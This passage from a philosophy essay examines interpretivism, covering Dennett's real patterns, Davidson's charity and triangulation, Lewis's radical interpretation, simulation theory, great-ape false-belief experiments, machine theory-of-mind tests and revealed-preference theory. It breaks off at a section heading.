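The Martian could study the alternatives too, by changing the broker's finger movements in his model, running it again, and finding that the market reacts in the same way. He would then have discovered the pattern through a great deal of computation, which supports Dennett's claim that it was there to find. People decide whether to take the intentional stance, but not how well it works. This also bears on the worry that List's options get their authority from our need for a shortcut, because that need explains why people look for a shortcut but can't make one work.

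### Counting the bits

Dennett still needs a standard for when a shortcut works, and that standard can't refer to anyone's needs. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) takes one from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who counts a series as random if no description of it is appreciably shorter than the series. Dennett concludes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a complete list, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

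He illustrates this with a rectangle of 900 dots, arranged in ten rows of 90. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white, and so on, so the picture shows five black bars. He then adds different amounts of random noise. One can describe the result by listing every dot, which takes 900 bits, or by stating the rule and correcting the exceptions.

Suppose, for illustration, that stating the rule and the number of wrong dots takes 60 bits. One method then lists the position of each wrong dot, using 10 bits each, because 10 bits can distinguish 1,024 positions. A shorter method numbers every possible *set* of wrong dots and gives only the number of the actual set. There are about 2⁴¹⁸ ways to pick 90 dots out of 900, so 418 bits are enough to identify one.

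| Noise | Wrong dots | Bits if each wrong dot is listed | Bits if the whole set gets one number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 150 | 130 |
| 10% | 90 | 960 | 478 |
| 25% | 225 | 2,310 | 785 |
| 50% | 450 | 4,560 | 955 |

At 10% noise, the first method takes more than 900 bits and the second takes about half that. Someone who knew only the first method might wrongly conclude that there was no pattern. At 50% noise, neither method helps, and Dennett accepts that no pattern is left in the dots, even though the same program drew the bars.

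The length of a description also depends on the language. Sending just the name "F" for one of the pictures would be cheating, because a system with a name for every possible picture would need names 900 bits long. But switching between general-purpose languages can still change the length by a fixed number of bits. That makes little difference for a lifetime of behaviour, but it could decide a close case with 900 dots. Dennett's standard therefore involves some convention, though the convention doesn't concern anyone's beliefs about the system.

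Treating a system as a chooser can save far more work than in the table's examples. In the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, every square on a grid is on or off. At each step, a square with exactly three neighbours on is on next, a square with exactly two stays as it is, and every other square is off. A large enough arrangement of squares can work as a computer, so it can play chess. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing arrangement containing a general-purpose computer would need about 10¹³ squares, which at a millimetre each would fill a screen three kilometres across. An observer could predict the computer's next chess move by applying the rule to trillions of squares for hundreds of thousands of steps, but if she realised that it was playing chess, she could look for a good move instead. Her prediction might fail, since the program might play badly or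 stray debris might break the machine. This world is completely deterministic and nothing in it is hidden, yet Dennett is happy to say that the arrangement performs intentional actions.

### Two observers, two patterns

Two people can find different patterns in the same data. In Dennett's example, Jones sees bars in a set of dots and accepts that he will be wrong about a third of the dots. Brown has found some regularity in what Jones calls noise, and with a more complicated rule he is wrong only 5% of the time. Both can get rich by betting on further dots, because Brown is right more often but Jones calculates faster and can place more bets. Dennett sees no reason to say that only one of the patterns is real.

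Dennett then has Brown and Jones interpret a person, Ella. Their accounts of what she believes and wants mostly agree, but sometimes they lead to different predictions, such as whether she will order steak or lobster, or even whether she will kill herself. Each man is right some of the time, and neither can learn anything from his failures that would help him improve. Dennett thinks there may then be no deeper fact about which account gives Ella's real beliefs and desires. Davidson had compared rival interpretations to Fahrenheit and Celsius, two scales for one temperature. Dennett thinks this comparison understates the conflict, because Brown and Jones expect different things to happen.

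Suppose Ella orders the lobster, as Brown expected, and Jones dismisses the order as noise. They agree about what she said to the waiter, but Brown thinks she acted on a preference, while Jones thinks the order was a lapse or an oddity that his account of her doesn't cover. If no deeper fact settles which of them is right, then whether the order expressed what she wanted depends on the interpreter. Dennett thought in 1981 that such cases would hardly ever arise with people, because human behaviour is rich enough to rule out nearly all the alternative interpretations. In 1991 he still claimed only that a lasting tie was possible. A philosopher such as Jerry Fodor, who takes beliefs to be structures in the brain, would expect the answer to be in Ella's brain.

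### Actual and ideal interpreters

Dennett's position is a form of interpretivism. Its central claim, according to Ball (2022) in *Intentionality, Point of View, and the Role of the Interpreter*, is that a person's mental states are those a correct interpretation attributes to her. Davidson asked in 1973 what evidence would allow someone to interpret a speaker without already knowing his language or attitudes. A year later Lewis turned this into a metaphysical question, asking how the physical facts determine what people believe and want. Both required interpreters to be charitable, which roughly means attributing as much rationality to the person as the circumstances allow.

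If the interpreter is an actual person, the view has trouble accounting for mistakes, since it implies that the auctioneer who took a seizure for a bid made it a bid. An actual interpreter also has her own interests and blind spots. Ball points out that it would be absurd to deny that bees see ultraviolet colours merely because we can't. He also considers Wittgenstein's remark that we could not understand a lion that spoke, and argues that if this is because lions care about different things, a correct interpretation should follow the lion's interests rather than ours.

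Most interpretivists therefore appeal to an idealised interpreter. Byrne's *Interpretivism* attributes to Dennett and Davidson the bold conjecture that there is no gap between our best judgements about what someone believes and wants and the truth about it. His Ideal Interpreter is an idealised human being who can discover exactly what you believe and desire, but it is hard to say how ideal she has to be. With ordinary abilities and evidence, she might miss a preference that the customer never reveals. We could instead give her whatever abilities she needs to get the right answer, but that wouldn't tell us what makes the answer right.

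Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, gives up the claim that an interpreter could always find out what someone believes. For him, to believe something is to be aptly interpretable as believing it, even if nobody is in a position to know. This leaves open what counts as apt. Curry (2020), in *Interpretivism and norms*, observes that people attribute beliefs by many different standards. An interpretivist must then either stop treating belief as essentially a matter of norms or accept that different norms apply in different contexts. If the norms for attributing choice also vary with context, a court and a shopkeeper could disagree about whether someone chose, and both could be right by their own standards.

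Krzysztof Posłajko has objected that interpreters add nothing, because it is enough to say that a belief is a set of dispositions to act and react in certain ways. Curry answers in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism* (2023) that something has to determine which dispositions belong to which belief. The customer is disposed to point at the vanilla, say "vanilla" and look disappointed if the tub is empty, along with thousands of other things. Curry thinks that if interpretation doesn't sort these dispositions into beliefs, dispositionalists will have to sort them by something underlying, such as the mechanisms that produce them. Like List, he needs a principled way to group things that physics leaves ungrouped.

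### Who interprets the interpreter?

*Interpretation* (2010) argues that interpretivism leads to either an infinite regress or a circle. Suppose the customer wants vanilla only because Bob interprets her as wanting it. To interpret her this way, Bob must believe that she wants vanilla. By the same theory, he believes this only because Carol interprets him as believing it, and Carol needs an interpreter too. Either the series never ends, or it returns to the customer, whose wants it was supposed to explain. Robert Williams, whom Ball quotes, raises a similar worry about Dennett. If facts about each person's beliefs held only relative to other people's perspectives, and those perspectives consisted partly of beliefs, the account would be full of circles. Williams concludes that Dennett should be read as describing how people attribute attitudes, not what attitudes are. Ball thinks this misreads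 Dennett.

On this theory, neither person has any attitudes until the other supplies them. One could accept this circle and say that two people give each other minds, like two playing cards that hold each other up, but each card already has its own weight and stiffness before it leans on the other.

The earlier idea that the customer only has to be *interpretable* is more promising. Nobody has to interpret her, as long as some assignment of beliefs and desires fits her behaviour by the right standards, and an assignment can fit even if nobody has thought of it. The regress therefore never starts. But this view doesn't need an actual interpreter, and Ball notes that neither Lewis nor Williams gives the interpreter's subjectivity any role. He keeps a small role for it by borrowing a point from John Hawthorne. Anyone who is interested in whether it will rain is also interested in whether it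 is *true* that it will rain, so every agent has an interest in truth. Ball relies only on interests that agents have simply by being agents, and he concludes that subjectivity matters to how we find out what people think, not to what makes it true that they think it.

Some interpretivists give interpretation a larger role. Mölder, in *Belief*, defends the view that it helps constitute belief, and Curry, in *Beliefs Are Real(ly for Social Animals)*, argues that beliefs can be socially constructed and still be real. Curry may well be right that socially constructed things can be real, as money is. But people already had minds when they invented money. If actual people have to construct beliefs, the first interpreters must have been able to interpret one another before anyone had interpreted them.

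Searle would have expected this trouble, since he denies that the attitudes that make something money are themselves observer-relative. On his view, a thermostat "wants" something only because people describe it that way, but their describing is real thought, which doesn't depend on anyone describing it. The customer thinks just as they do, so her choice should not depend on observers the way a banknote's status as money does.

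Dennett partly agrees with Searle. He says that Martians who observe, theorise and predict must regard themselves as intentional systems, so they must have the concept even if they never apply it to us. He adds that wherever there are intelligent beings, the patterns are there "whether or not we care to see them". An interpreter can therefore have a mind without anyone else interpreting it. He denies, however, that this puts people in a different category from thermostats. In other work from the 1980s he argued that human thoughts get their meaning from natural selection, much as the states of a vending machine get theirs from its designers. His reply answers Searle only because the pattern, or the history behind it, exists even when nobody observes it. Searle could still object that a pattern in behaviour isn't the same thing as thinking, but that objection would be about what goes on inside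 people and would no longer have much to do with observers.

### Evidence of agency or definition of it?

For Dennett, a system is a believer because treating it as one successfully predicts its behaviour. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) proposes treating such success as evidence instead. If treating a system as an agent explains it well, that is a reason to think it really is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that its holder can drive but doesn't give her the ability. This version faces no regress, because the evidence requires an observer but the agency doesn't.

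List asks whether a system is an intentional agent, whether it has alternatives, and whether it has causal control over what it does. He says a system that passes all three tests has free will in a practically useful sense. The second test relies on agential possibilities. The third requires that the system's goals and beliefs make the difference to its actions. When List raises his arm to vote, for example, he wouldn't have raised it without the intention to vote, and in similar circumstances he would have raised it again with the same intention. The exact state of his neurons isn't the difference-maker in this sense, because a slightly different state would have produced the same vote.

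List thinks some AI systems may pass these tests. Their algorithms may be deterministic, but he thinks this doesn't close their options any more than deterministic physics would close ours. Whether they have beliefs is a harder question, since a language model may give conflicting answers when users reword a question. As evidence that they might, List cites Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark, who found individual units in language models that encode places and dates, which suggests an internal map of the world. In reply to the objection that many systems act only when prompted, he compares them to a hibernating animal, whose agency is dormant part of the time. He says passing the tests would not show that a system was conscious or that it could bear moral responsibility, which also requires a capacity for moral thought.

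List does not count thermostats or chess computers as choosers. He thinks a chess computer can be described equally well without mentioning goals or options, as a system that goes from each board position to exactly one next position. That is doubtful for a good chess program. To state the rule for its moves without mentioning its objective, one would have to specify its move in every position, and there are far too many positions. List concedes in a footnote that a rule that refers to the program's objective may not have eliminated choice.

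The example also makes List's evidence look more like a definition. He defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target or rankings of outcomes. A chess computer represents the board and ranks positions, so it seems to have both. List excludes it because a simpler explanation is available, and adds that a system would qualify if it were so complex that only intentional explanations were practically feasible. But what is feasible depends on who is explaining, and every explanation is feasible for Nozick's Martians. List can say that the Martians don't need this evidence. He then has to say what disqualifies the chess computer, other than that we can easily explain it in another way.

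### Predictions in new situations

A good record of predicting a system is limited evidence about how it will behave in untested situations. This matters for arguments about dangerous AI, which often claim that a system will pursue a harmful goal in situations unlike any that people have tested. If calling the system an agent only means that the intentional stance has predicted it well so far, the label adds no reason to expect the predictions to stay accurate. One could instead call a system an agent only if the stance would also work in new situations. That requirement is sensible, but past behaviour alone can't show that a system meets it. One also needs some idea of why the stance works, for example from how the system represents its goals or how training shaped it.

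One chess program might search ahead for good moves, while another looks them up in a table of positions from past tournaments. As long as opponents stick to those positions, assuming that a program wants to win predicts both programs' moves equally well. If an opponent makes a strange move that leads to a position outside the table, the second program has nothing to look up. Dennett could fairly say that the stance never predicted the second program over a wide enough range, and that the games so far were too few to show it. But someone who had read the code would have known this before the strange move.

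Dennett does think that success over a wide enough range of cases is evidence of how a system works inside. As designers try to make a system handle more kinds of input, its complexity tends to grow so fast that no machine could run it. The brain is finite and quick, yet it copes with new cases almost without limit, so he infers that it must represent things in a compact, extendable way. By the same reasoning, a program that plays well from any position is very unlikely to be looking up its moves in a table. It could still be using any of several compact procedures, and two that have matched in every game so far might choose different moves in the next.

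## Whether the interpreter needs a mind like ours

Under Dennett's rules, the predictor gives Alice the beliefs and desires she *ought* to have. A human predictor can rely on their own sense of what is reasonable, but it is less clear what a Martian, a chimpanzee or a computer program would rely on. If only a mind like ours can find choices in human behaviour, and if choosing consists in being interpretable as choosing, then choice depends on a particular kind of observer.

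"A mind like ours" could mean a mind that works the way the other person's does, or only one that shares that person's standards of reasoning and most of their ordinary beliefs. The interpreter may need neither if she has an accurate theory of the person, just as a vet can understand horses without having a horse's mind.

### Charity

Davidson's interpreter starts out knowing neither a speaker's language nor her beliefs, and needs to know each to work out the other. Suppose Alice points at a tub of banana ice cream and says "That's vanilla." She may have mistaken the banana for vanilla, or "vanilla" may be her word for banana. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson proposed a theory that settles a speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her words together, and that someone could check without already understanding her language.

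Davidson's way out of the circle was to find "a method for holding one factor steady while the other is studied" (quoted in Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas, *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*). He held belief steady by assuming that people are mostly right about what is in front of them. If Alice and her friends nearly always say "vanilla" when they are looking at vanilla, that is probably what the word means, and the banana was a slip.

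This assumption is the principle of charity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* divides it into two parts. Coherence is the assumption that a person's beliefs fit together and make sense of her behaviour. Correspondence is the assumption that her simplest beliefs are about the things around her that cause them. An interpreter might start by guessing that a repeated sound refers to rabbits, test this against what the speaker says later, and keep adjusting the meanings and beliefs he attributes to her until they are stable. Any particular attribution can turn out to be wrong, but Davidson thought that nobody could give up charity itself, because without it there would be no interpretation to correct.

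Charity places no condition on what the interpreter is made of. She needs mostly true beliefs about the surroundings, which a Martian who can see the tubs could have. She also needs to recognise which beliefs and desires support which actions. An interpreter who took wanting vanilla to be a reason for ordering chocolate could not make sense of Alice. But an interpreter can understand a standard without following it. For example, a logician who rejects the rule that every statement is either true or false can still predict what students who accept it will infer. Charity therefore seems to require only that the interpreter understand Alice's standards, although Davidson wanted the interpreter to share them.

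He had another reason for thinking that she would share them. He took a complete failure to translate a creature's noises as evidence that it has no language, rather than an untranslatable one. On this view, any Martian who thinks at all agrees with us about a great deal. Every possible interpreter would then be enough like us to meet the requirement.

### A second creature

Coherence and correspondence can conflict. Suppose Alice says that she wants vanilla, looks straight at the vanilla tub and leaves without ordering. Either she failed to recognise it, which makes her wrong about her surroundings, or she behaved irrationally. An interpreter will usually conclude that Alice was mistaken. To do so, the interpreter needs the idea of a mistake, and Davidson argued that nobody could have this idea without another speaker.

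Ludwig (2011), in *Triangulation Triangulated*, sets out Davidson's argument that to have beliefs, a creature must have the concept of a belief, and therefore the idea that a belief can be false. A man who is surprised to find no coin in his pocket has this idea, because he realises that what he believed was false. Davidson compares a solitary thinker to someone bolted to the ground, who can see which direction a tree is in but can't take a bearing from a second place, and so can't give any meaning to the question of how far away it is. In this analogy, the second place stands for another person's point of view, and the baseline between the two places stands for a shared language.

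The tub, the light it reflects and the activity in Alice's retina all help cause her belief that there is vanilla. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, Davidson also used triangulation between interpreter and subject to determine which of these causes the belief is about. Alice and Bob both respond to the tub and to each other's responses, but Bob never responds to Alice's retina. Her belief is therefore about the tub, the cause they share.

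If this is right, then animals without language have no beliefs or desires, and a dog never really chooses between two bowls. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that Davidson still allowed such animals some mental life and thought that mental terms could help us predict their behavior.

The argument also implies that if the customer's duplicate appeared at the counter with no past, she would mean nothing by "vanilla", even with an audience. Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and turning a dead tree into an exact copy of him. He denied that this "Swampman" would have thoughts, because it had no history of dealing with people and things. On this account, thought is relational because it depends on earlier contact with other speakers, but it doesn't depend on anyone watching now.

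Ludwig thinks the argument fails. One person can supply both points of view if she occupies them at different times. She might see what looks like a man on a hillside, then walk closer and find a small withered tree. She has to give up one of her beliefs to keep the rest consistent, so she has a use for the idea of a false belief even if she has nobody to talk to. We can also recognise another creature's point of view without sharing a language with it. In Norman Malcolm's example, a dog chases a cat and barks up an oak, although the cat has slipped into a different tree. The obvious explanation is that the dog thinks the cat is in the oak.

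Ludwig adds that we check which concepts someone has by looking at what she can do with them, not how she acquired them. So even if the rest of the argument worked, being *able* to communicate might be enough. By this reasoning, the duplicate wouldn't need a past either.

Couto (2022), in *Can There be Thought Without Words?*, reads Davidson as making the more modest claim that we could never confirm that creatures without language think. This claim is about what interpreters can find out, so it leaves open whether the dog chooses.

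Even on the stronger reading, the second creature only has to respond to some of the same things as the first, in ways the first can recognise. It doesn't have to be human. If a Martian grouped things so differently that it never reacted to tubs as tubs, its reactions and Alice's would not converge on tubs. The two creatures must therefore be alike in some respects, but a dog and its owner meet this requirement whenever they both go after a ball.

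### Putting oneself in the other person's place

An interpreter who simply maximises agreement can get the wrong answer. Richard Grandy, who proposed an alternative in *Reference, meaning, and belief* (1973), imagined a guest, Paul, who arrives at a party and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The only man Paul can see with a martini glass is drinking water from it, and he isn't a philosopher. A philosopher is drinking the only martini at the party, but he is out in the garden, where Paul can't see him. A very charitable interpreter could credit Paul with a true belief about the man in the garden. It is much more plausible that Paul has a false belief about the man in front of him, since anyone might have made that mistake.

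Under Grandy's principle of humanity, we should prefer the interpretation in which a person's beliefs and desires are connected to each other, and to the world, much as our own are. Paul can then have any number of false beliefs, as long as we can see how he might have come to hold them. The interpreter no longer has to agree with him, but she has to know how someone in his position would think.

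One way to work that out is to imagine being in his position. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) describes a dispute over whether people normally do it this way. According to the "theory-theory", people have tacit knowledge of psychological laws. One such law might be that someone who wants an outcome, and believes that an action will bring it about, will decide to take that action if nothing interferes. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal in 1986, and later Alvin Goldman, replied that people can manage without such laws because they have decision-making machinery of their own. If a friend wants sushi and believes that she can order it from a certain restaurant, Bob can imagine wanting and believing the same things, let his own machinery produce a decision without acting on it, and conclude that she will call the restaurant. Bob is using his own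 mind as a model, much as engineers can predict how an aeroplane will fly by testing a model of it instead of calculating from aerodynamic theory.

This method depends on the interpreter being like the person interpreted. Dennett objected that if he imagines being a suspension bridge in the wind, what he imagines will depend on what he knows about bridges, so imagining being another person must also rely on a theory. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble each other in a way that people and bridges don't. Frank Jackson replied that the simulator must then be relying on a theory that people are alike. But the simulator doesn't need a theory of the likeness as long as it exists, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure and not because of any theory of chemistry. The drawback is that a simulator can be wrong about the likeness without noticing.

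People make the mistakes that simulation would produce. They often assume that others know what they themselves know, which psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Simulation theorists say this happens because people start from their own state of mind and adjust it only where they notice a difference, and because adjusting takes effort. For example, if Bob thinks one candidate in an election is obviously better, he may fail to keep his own preference out of the simulation when he predicts how an acquaintance will vote.

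Huntington's disease provides more direct evidence. People with the disease often have difficulty feeling disgust and recognising it in faces, even though they still know what disgust is. This fits the idea that people read the emotion by partly re-creating it. However, these patients can recognise disgust from visual cues other than faces. The philosopher Luca Barlassina concludes that simulation and theory both play a part. If so, a creature that could not feel disgust at all might still learn to recognise it, with more effort and from different clues.

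Heal herself limits simulation to processes that make rational sense. If a friend has taken a drug, imagining her beliefs won't tell Bob what the drug will do to her, so he needs information about its effects. In other cases, simulation depends on the interpreter and subject reasoning alike. A silicon Martian that reasoned as we do could simulate Alice's choice of flavour as well as Bob could.

A Martian that reasoned differently from us could not simulate our reasoning, but it might not need to. The encyclopedia describes an imaginary "super-reasoner", Rosanna, who forms an image of a banana from her detailed knowledge of vision, without using her own visual system. On one common definition she isn't simulating, but her image could be just as accurate. Simulation theorists are mostly explaining how people actually arrive at their attributions, and that explanation can't rule out other ways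 of arriving at them.

### Reasons without a physical pattern

A creature that doesn't share people's interests may also have trouble finding their reasons. Noam Chomsky, whom Ball cites, pointed out that we count seawater as water but not tea, even though seawater contains far more chemicals besides H₂O than a cup of tea does. Human concerns explain this division, rather than chemistry. John McDowell argued similarly that someone who didn't share a community's concerns might be unable to see what the things that community admires have in common.

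Reasons for buying an ice cream are just as varied. The day may be hot, it may be a child's birthday, or a friend may have failed an exam. These occasions have no physical feature in common. A Martian with no interest in treats could list every occasion it had seen and still not know whether a funeral or a promotion belonged on the list.

This argument is right about the physics, but people react to these reasons, and the Martian can observe their reactions. An anthropologist can learn which foods a community considers unclean, and can predict its reaction to an unfamiliar one, without feeling any revulsion herself. She has to find out what matters to the people she studies, but she doesn't have to care about the same things. She will probably need more examples than a child growing up in the community, and she will make more mistakes in unusual cases.

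Ball reaches a similar conclusion, that interpreter and subject need to share only a sensitivity to truth. He also discusses Deborah Tollefsen's proposed condition that it must make sense to the interpreter that the action made sense to the *agent*. Only something with a grasp of reasons could meet this condition, so a table of past behaviour could not. Yet the interpreter can meet it without finding the agent's reasons attractive. Ball adds that an interpreter may discover that the agent's standards of reasoning are better than her own and adopt them, which would be impossible if she could detect only reasoning that matched hers.

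The Martian might know that people buy ice cream for a friend who has failed an exam, yet not understand consolation. That would be a serious gap in its understanding of people, but the Martian could still tell that Alice chose to buy the ice cream, and which belief and desire led her to do it.

### A theory instead of a likeness

In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) gives a fuller account of what such a theory would contain. He imagines knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and what he would do in other circumstances, and asks what determines Karl's beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words. Lewis sometimes speaks of a "mighty knower" who works this out, but he uses this figure to dramatise the question. He proposes six constraints on the answer.

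| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and desires what he ought to, allowing for his life history |
| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what his body does |
| Truthfulness | His attitudes fit a convention of speaking truthfully in his language |
| Generativity | A finite and reasonably simple set of rules gives the meanings of his sentences |
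| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally expresses what he believes |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

The Rationalization Principle is the closest to choice. It starts with a set of things Karl's body might do at a given moment, exactly one of which will happen. The one that happens must have at least as much expected utility as any of the others, given the beliefs and desires we assign to him. In an invented example, Karl values vanilla at 10, chocolate at 12, and an empty tub at 0. He is 90% sure that there is vanilla left but only 50% sure about the chocolate. Asking for vanilla is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 to him, and asking for chocolate is worth 0.5 × 12 = 6, so the assignment fits if he asks for vanilla. If we had assigned him a value of 20 for chocolate, asking for it would have been worth 10, and the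 assignment would not have fit his asking for vanilla.

Stranger assignments of beliefs and desires also fit Karl's behaviour. He might want to suffer and believe that vanilla is the nastiest flavour. Charity excludes this assignment. Lewis's preferred method is to apply Charity and Rationalization together before considering language, and to treat Karl's speech as more behaviour to explain. Lewis thought Davidson relied too heavily on language and too little on everything else people do. His approach also extends to creatures that don't speak.

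His version of charity is close to Grandy's principle of humanity. Karl can disagree with us, as long as a single method of learning from experience would lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence and roughly to Karl's given his. A common set of basic values must also be able to produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Karl's desires given his beliefs. The match need only be rough, to allow for differences in upbringing, such as whether Karl learned to like raw eel.

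On Lewis's account, an interpreter needs a theory about creatures like Karl but doesn't have to be like him. Lewis admits that the standard is only our opinion and replies, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" A Martian who used its own opinion in the same way would attribute Martian desires to Karl. But Lewis takes the constraints from a particular theory, the common-sense platitudes about persons that he thinks define belief and desire. A Martian with other platitudes would be looking for something other than beliefs and desires. It could avoid this by learning our platitudes, including what people tend to value, just as the anthropologist learned which foods were unclean.

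It is less certain that the constraints leave only one answer. Lewis accepted that a compulsive thief, for example, might have desires so confused that several imperfect interpretations are equally good. He refused to believe that two quite different interpretations could both fit perfectly. If somebody proved that they could, he said, this would show that we had overlooked a constraint. He labelled this statement "Credo" and gave no argument for it.

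Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, brings back likeness, this time between an individual and others of its kind. Suppose one calculator from a mass-produced model is defective, so that one of its hardware states no longer has its usual effects. In the other calculators, this state stores a particular number in register 17. Lewis thinks we should say that the defective one has the number there too, because that is what the state means in machines of its kind. Similarly, Karl might desire fame even if nothing in his own behaviour suggested it, because he is in the state that counts as a desire for fame in other people.

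Lewis therefore says that Karl's mental states are intrinsic to him, but that what makes them the particular states they are depends to a limited extent on others of his kind. An exact duplicate of Karl could want different things if it belonged to a different kind. Karl's likeness to other people matters here, whether or not any of them interprets him.

### Apes that anticipate a mistake

In *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (2016), Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues tested interpreters that have no language. They showed videos to chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans and tracked their eyes, using a method psychologists developed for human infants. In one video, a person in an ape costume hits a man and hides in one of two haystacks. While the man is away fetching a stick, the attacker leaves the scene. The man then returns and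 walks up between the haystacks. Of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack as he approached, 20 looked first at the one where he wrongly believed the attacker was hiding. In a second experiment, with an object hidden in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 apes looked first at the box the man would mistakenly search.

Chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as the haystack result about one time in ten, and one at least as uneven as the box result less than one time in fifty. The attacker and the object were gone when the man came back, so the apes weren't simply looking where they knew either one was. But they could have followed a rule such as "people search where they last saw something" without any idea of belief.

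Kano, Krupenye and colleagues weakened that explanation in 2019. They let apes try out a barrier that looked solid from a distance. Up close, it was see-through for some apes and opaque for others. The apes then watched a man behind a similar barrier while someone moved an object. Apes that had learned the barrier was opaque tended to anticipate that he would search in the wrong place, whereas those that had learned it was see-through did not. The two barriers looked the same from a distance, so the apes must have relied on their own earlier experience of trying to see through one.

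This result fits simulation well, although an ape could also have learned a fact about barriers and applied it to the man. Either way, it counts against the view that only a language user can anticipate another creature's mistakes. We can learn less from it about interpreters very unlike us, because apes are our closest living relatives and have eyes, hands and many interests like ours.

### What machines learn from us

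Computer programs are built less like us. In an early example, *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Neil Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a neural network to watch simple artificial agents search an 11-by-11 grid for coloured objects, and to predict what each agent would do next. From a few past episodes, the network learned to tell which object an agent preferred. Some agents could see only nearby squares. When an object moved while an agent couldn't see it, the network predicted that the agent would still head for the old location, although nobody had programmed the network with a rule about false beliefs.

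Language models soon passed written versions of such tests, but small changes to the tests could make them fail. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Tomer Ullman (2023) used a story about a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly said that a person who reads the label without seeing inside will expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, the model still said the person would expect chocolate.

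Later tests found similar weaknesses in stronger models. In *Explore Theory of Mind*, Melanie Sclar and colleagues (2025) present a program that searches for story structures that a model gets wrong. On the resulting stories, accuracy was as low as 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. Those figures are worst cases, so they are a poor guide to how often the models fail in ordinary use. But they suggest that the models succeeded on familiar stories partly because the stories were familiar.

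*SimpleToM* (Yuling Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested separately whether a model can tell what a person believes and whether it can predict what she will do. In one story, Mary takes a can of crisps to a supermarket checkout, and the crisps inside are mouldy. GPT-4o correctly answered more than 95% of the questions about whether characters like Mary were aware of the problem, but only about half of the questions about what they would do next. Reminding the model of its earlier answer improved its predictions considerably. So it had the relevant information but often failed to use it, which is a serious fault in an interpreter of choices. Developers have since released much stronger models, and these results don't show how well those would do.

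If a newer model passes every such test, a critic can still reply that it got its understanding from people. Language models learn from text in which people constantly describe one another as wanting, believing and choosing. Even Rabinowitz's network had help from its designers, who gave it one component for an agent's lasting character and another for its current state of mind, and trained it on agents that already pursued objects.

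The reply is correct about where the assumptions came from, but it doesn't show that an interpreter has to be like us. If an accurate theory is enough, the interpreter can learn it from books. Human children don't work out the platitudes about persons from nothing either. But success with a theory learned from humans doesn't show that a mind with no human teachers would ever have found the same pattern, and existing machines provide almost no evidence on that question.

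Better evidence would come from a system that had never read human language and had no built-in division of the world into agents and objects. Researchers could train it on recordings of a shop, only to predict where every visible surface will be a moment later. Then they could empty the chocolate tub while a regular customer has her back turned. If the system predicts that she will ask for chocolate anyway, but stops predicting this when she has seen the tub emptied, it is tracking something much like what she believes. The researchers would also have to check that it isn't just using a simple rule about where people look, perhaps by changing what she wants as well as what she has seen, and then repeat the test with animals whose interests differ from ours. Even then, human judgment would have shaped the test, because the researchers would have chosen the shop, the cameras and the customer.

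## Inferring preferences from what is chosen

Lewis imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about Karl. An economist usually knows much less, perhaps only what Karl bought and what things cost. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed that economists could work from purchases and prices and stop guessing at satisfaction, which nobody knew how to measure. In his view, if a shopper buys one thing when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers what she bought.

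Inferring a preference from a single purchase is trivial, because whatever anyone does would reveal a preference for doing it. The idea has content only because purchases can contradict each other.

### Purchases that contradict each other

Samuelson's weak axiom concerns bundles, which are lists of quantities. If a shopper buys bundle A when she could have afforded a different bundle B, she must never buy B when she could have afforded A. Suppose Alice spends £10 a week on tubs of ice cream, and the prices change between two weeks. Bundle A is four tubs of vanilla and two of chocolate, and bundle B is two of vanilla and four of chocolate.

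| | Vanilla | Chocolate | Cost of A | Cost of B | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | £2 | £1 | £10 | £8 | A |
| Week 2 | £1 | £2 | £8 | £10 | B |

In week 1 she bought A when she could have bought B and had £2 left for two more tubs of chocolate. If she likes having more ice cream, she must prefer A to B. In week 2 she bought B when she could have bought A and two more tubs of vanilla, so by the same reasoning she must prefer B to A. No fixed ranking fits both weeks. If she had instead spent £8 each week, on B in week 1 and on A in week 2, her choices would be consistent, because the other bundle would have cost more than she spent.

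With three or more goods, a shopper's choices can be inconsistent even if she never contradicts herself over any two bundles. For example, she might choose A over B one week, B over C another week, and C over A in a third, each time unable to afford the remaining bundle. The generalised axiom of revealed preference rules out such cycles of any length, but allows her to be indifferent between bundles.

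In 1967 Sydney Afriat proved a theorem that connects this test to utility, a number for how good each bundle is for the shopper. A finite list of prices and purchases passes the generalised axiom exactly when some utility function makes every purchase the best she could afford. One version of the theorem uses two numbers for each week, the utility U of what she bought and a positive number λ for how much an extra pound was worth to her. For each week, the utility of any other week's bundle must be at most U + λ × (what that bundle would have cost this week − what she spent this week). Alice's purchases would require U(B) ≤ U(A) − 2λ₁ and U(A) ≤ U(B) − 2λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −2λ₁ − 2λ₂, which is impossible because both λs must be positive.

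The theorem assumes that a shopper can always be made a little better off, for example by having more. Without this assumption, a function that gives every bundle the same utility would fit any list of purchases, because nothing she bought could be worse than anything else. The theorem shows that Alice's purchases match those of someone who maximises a utility function, which makes her at least an as-if agent, but it doesn't imply that she calculates anything.

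### The menu comes first

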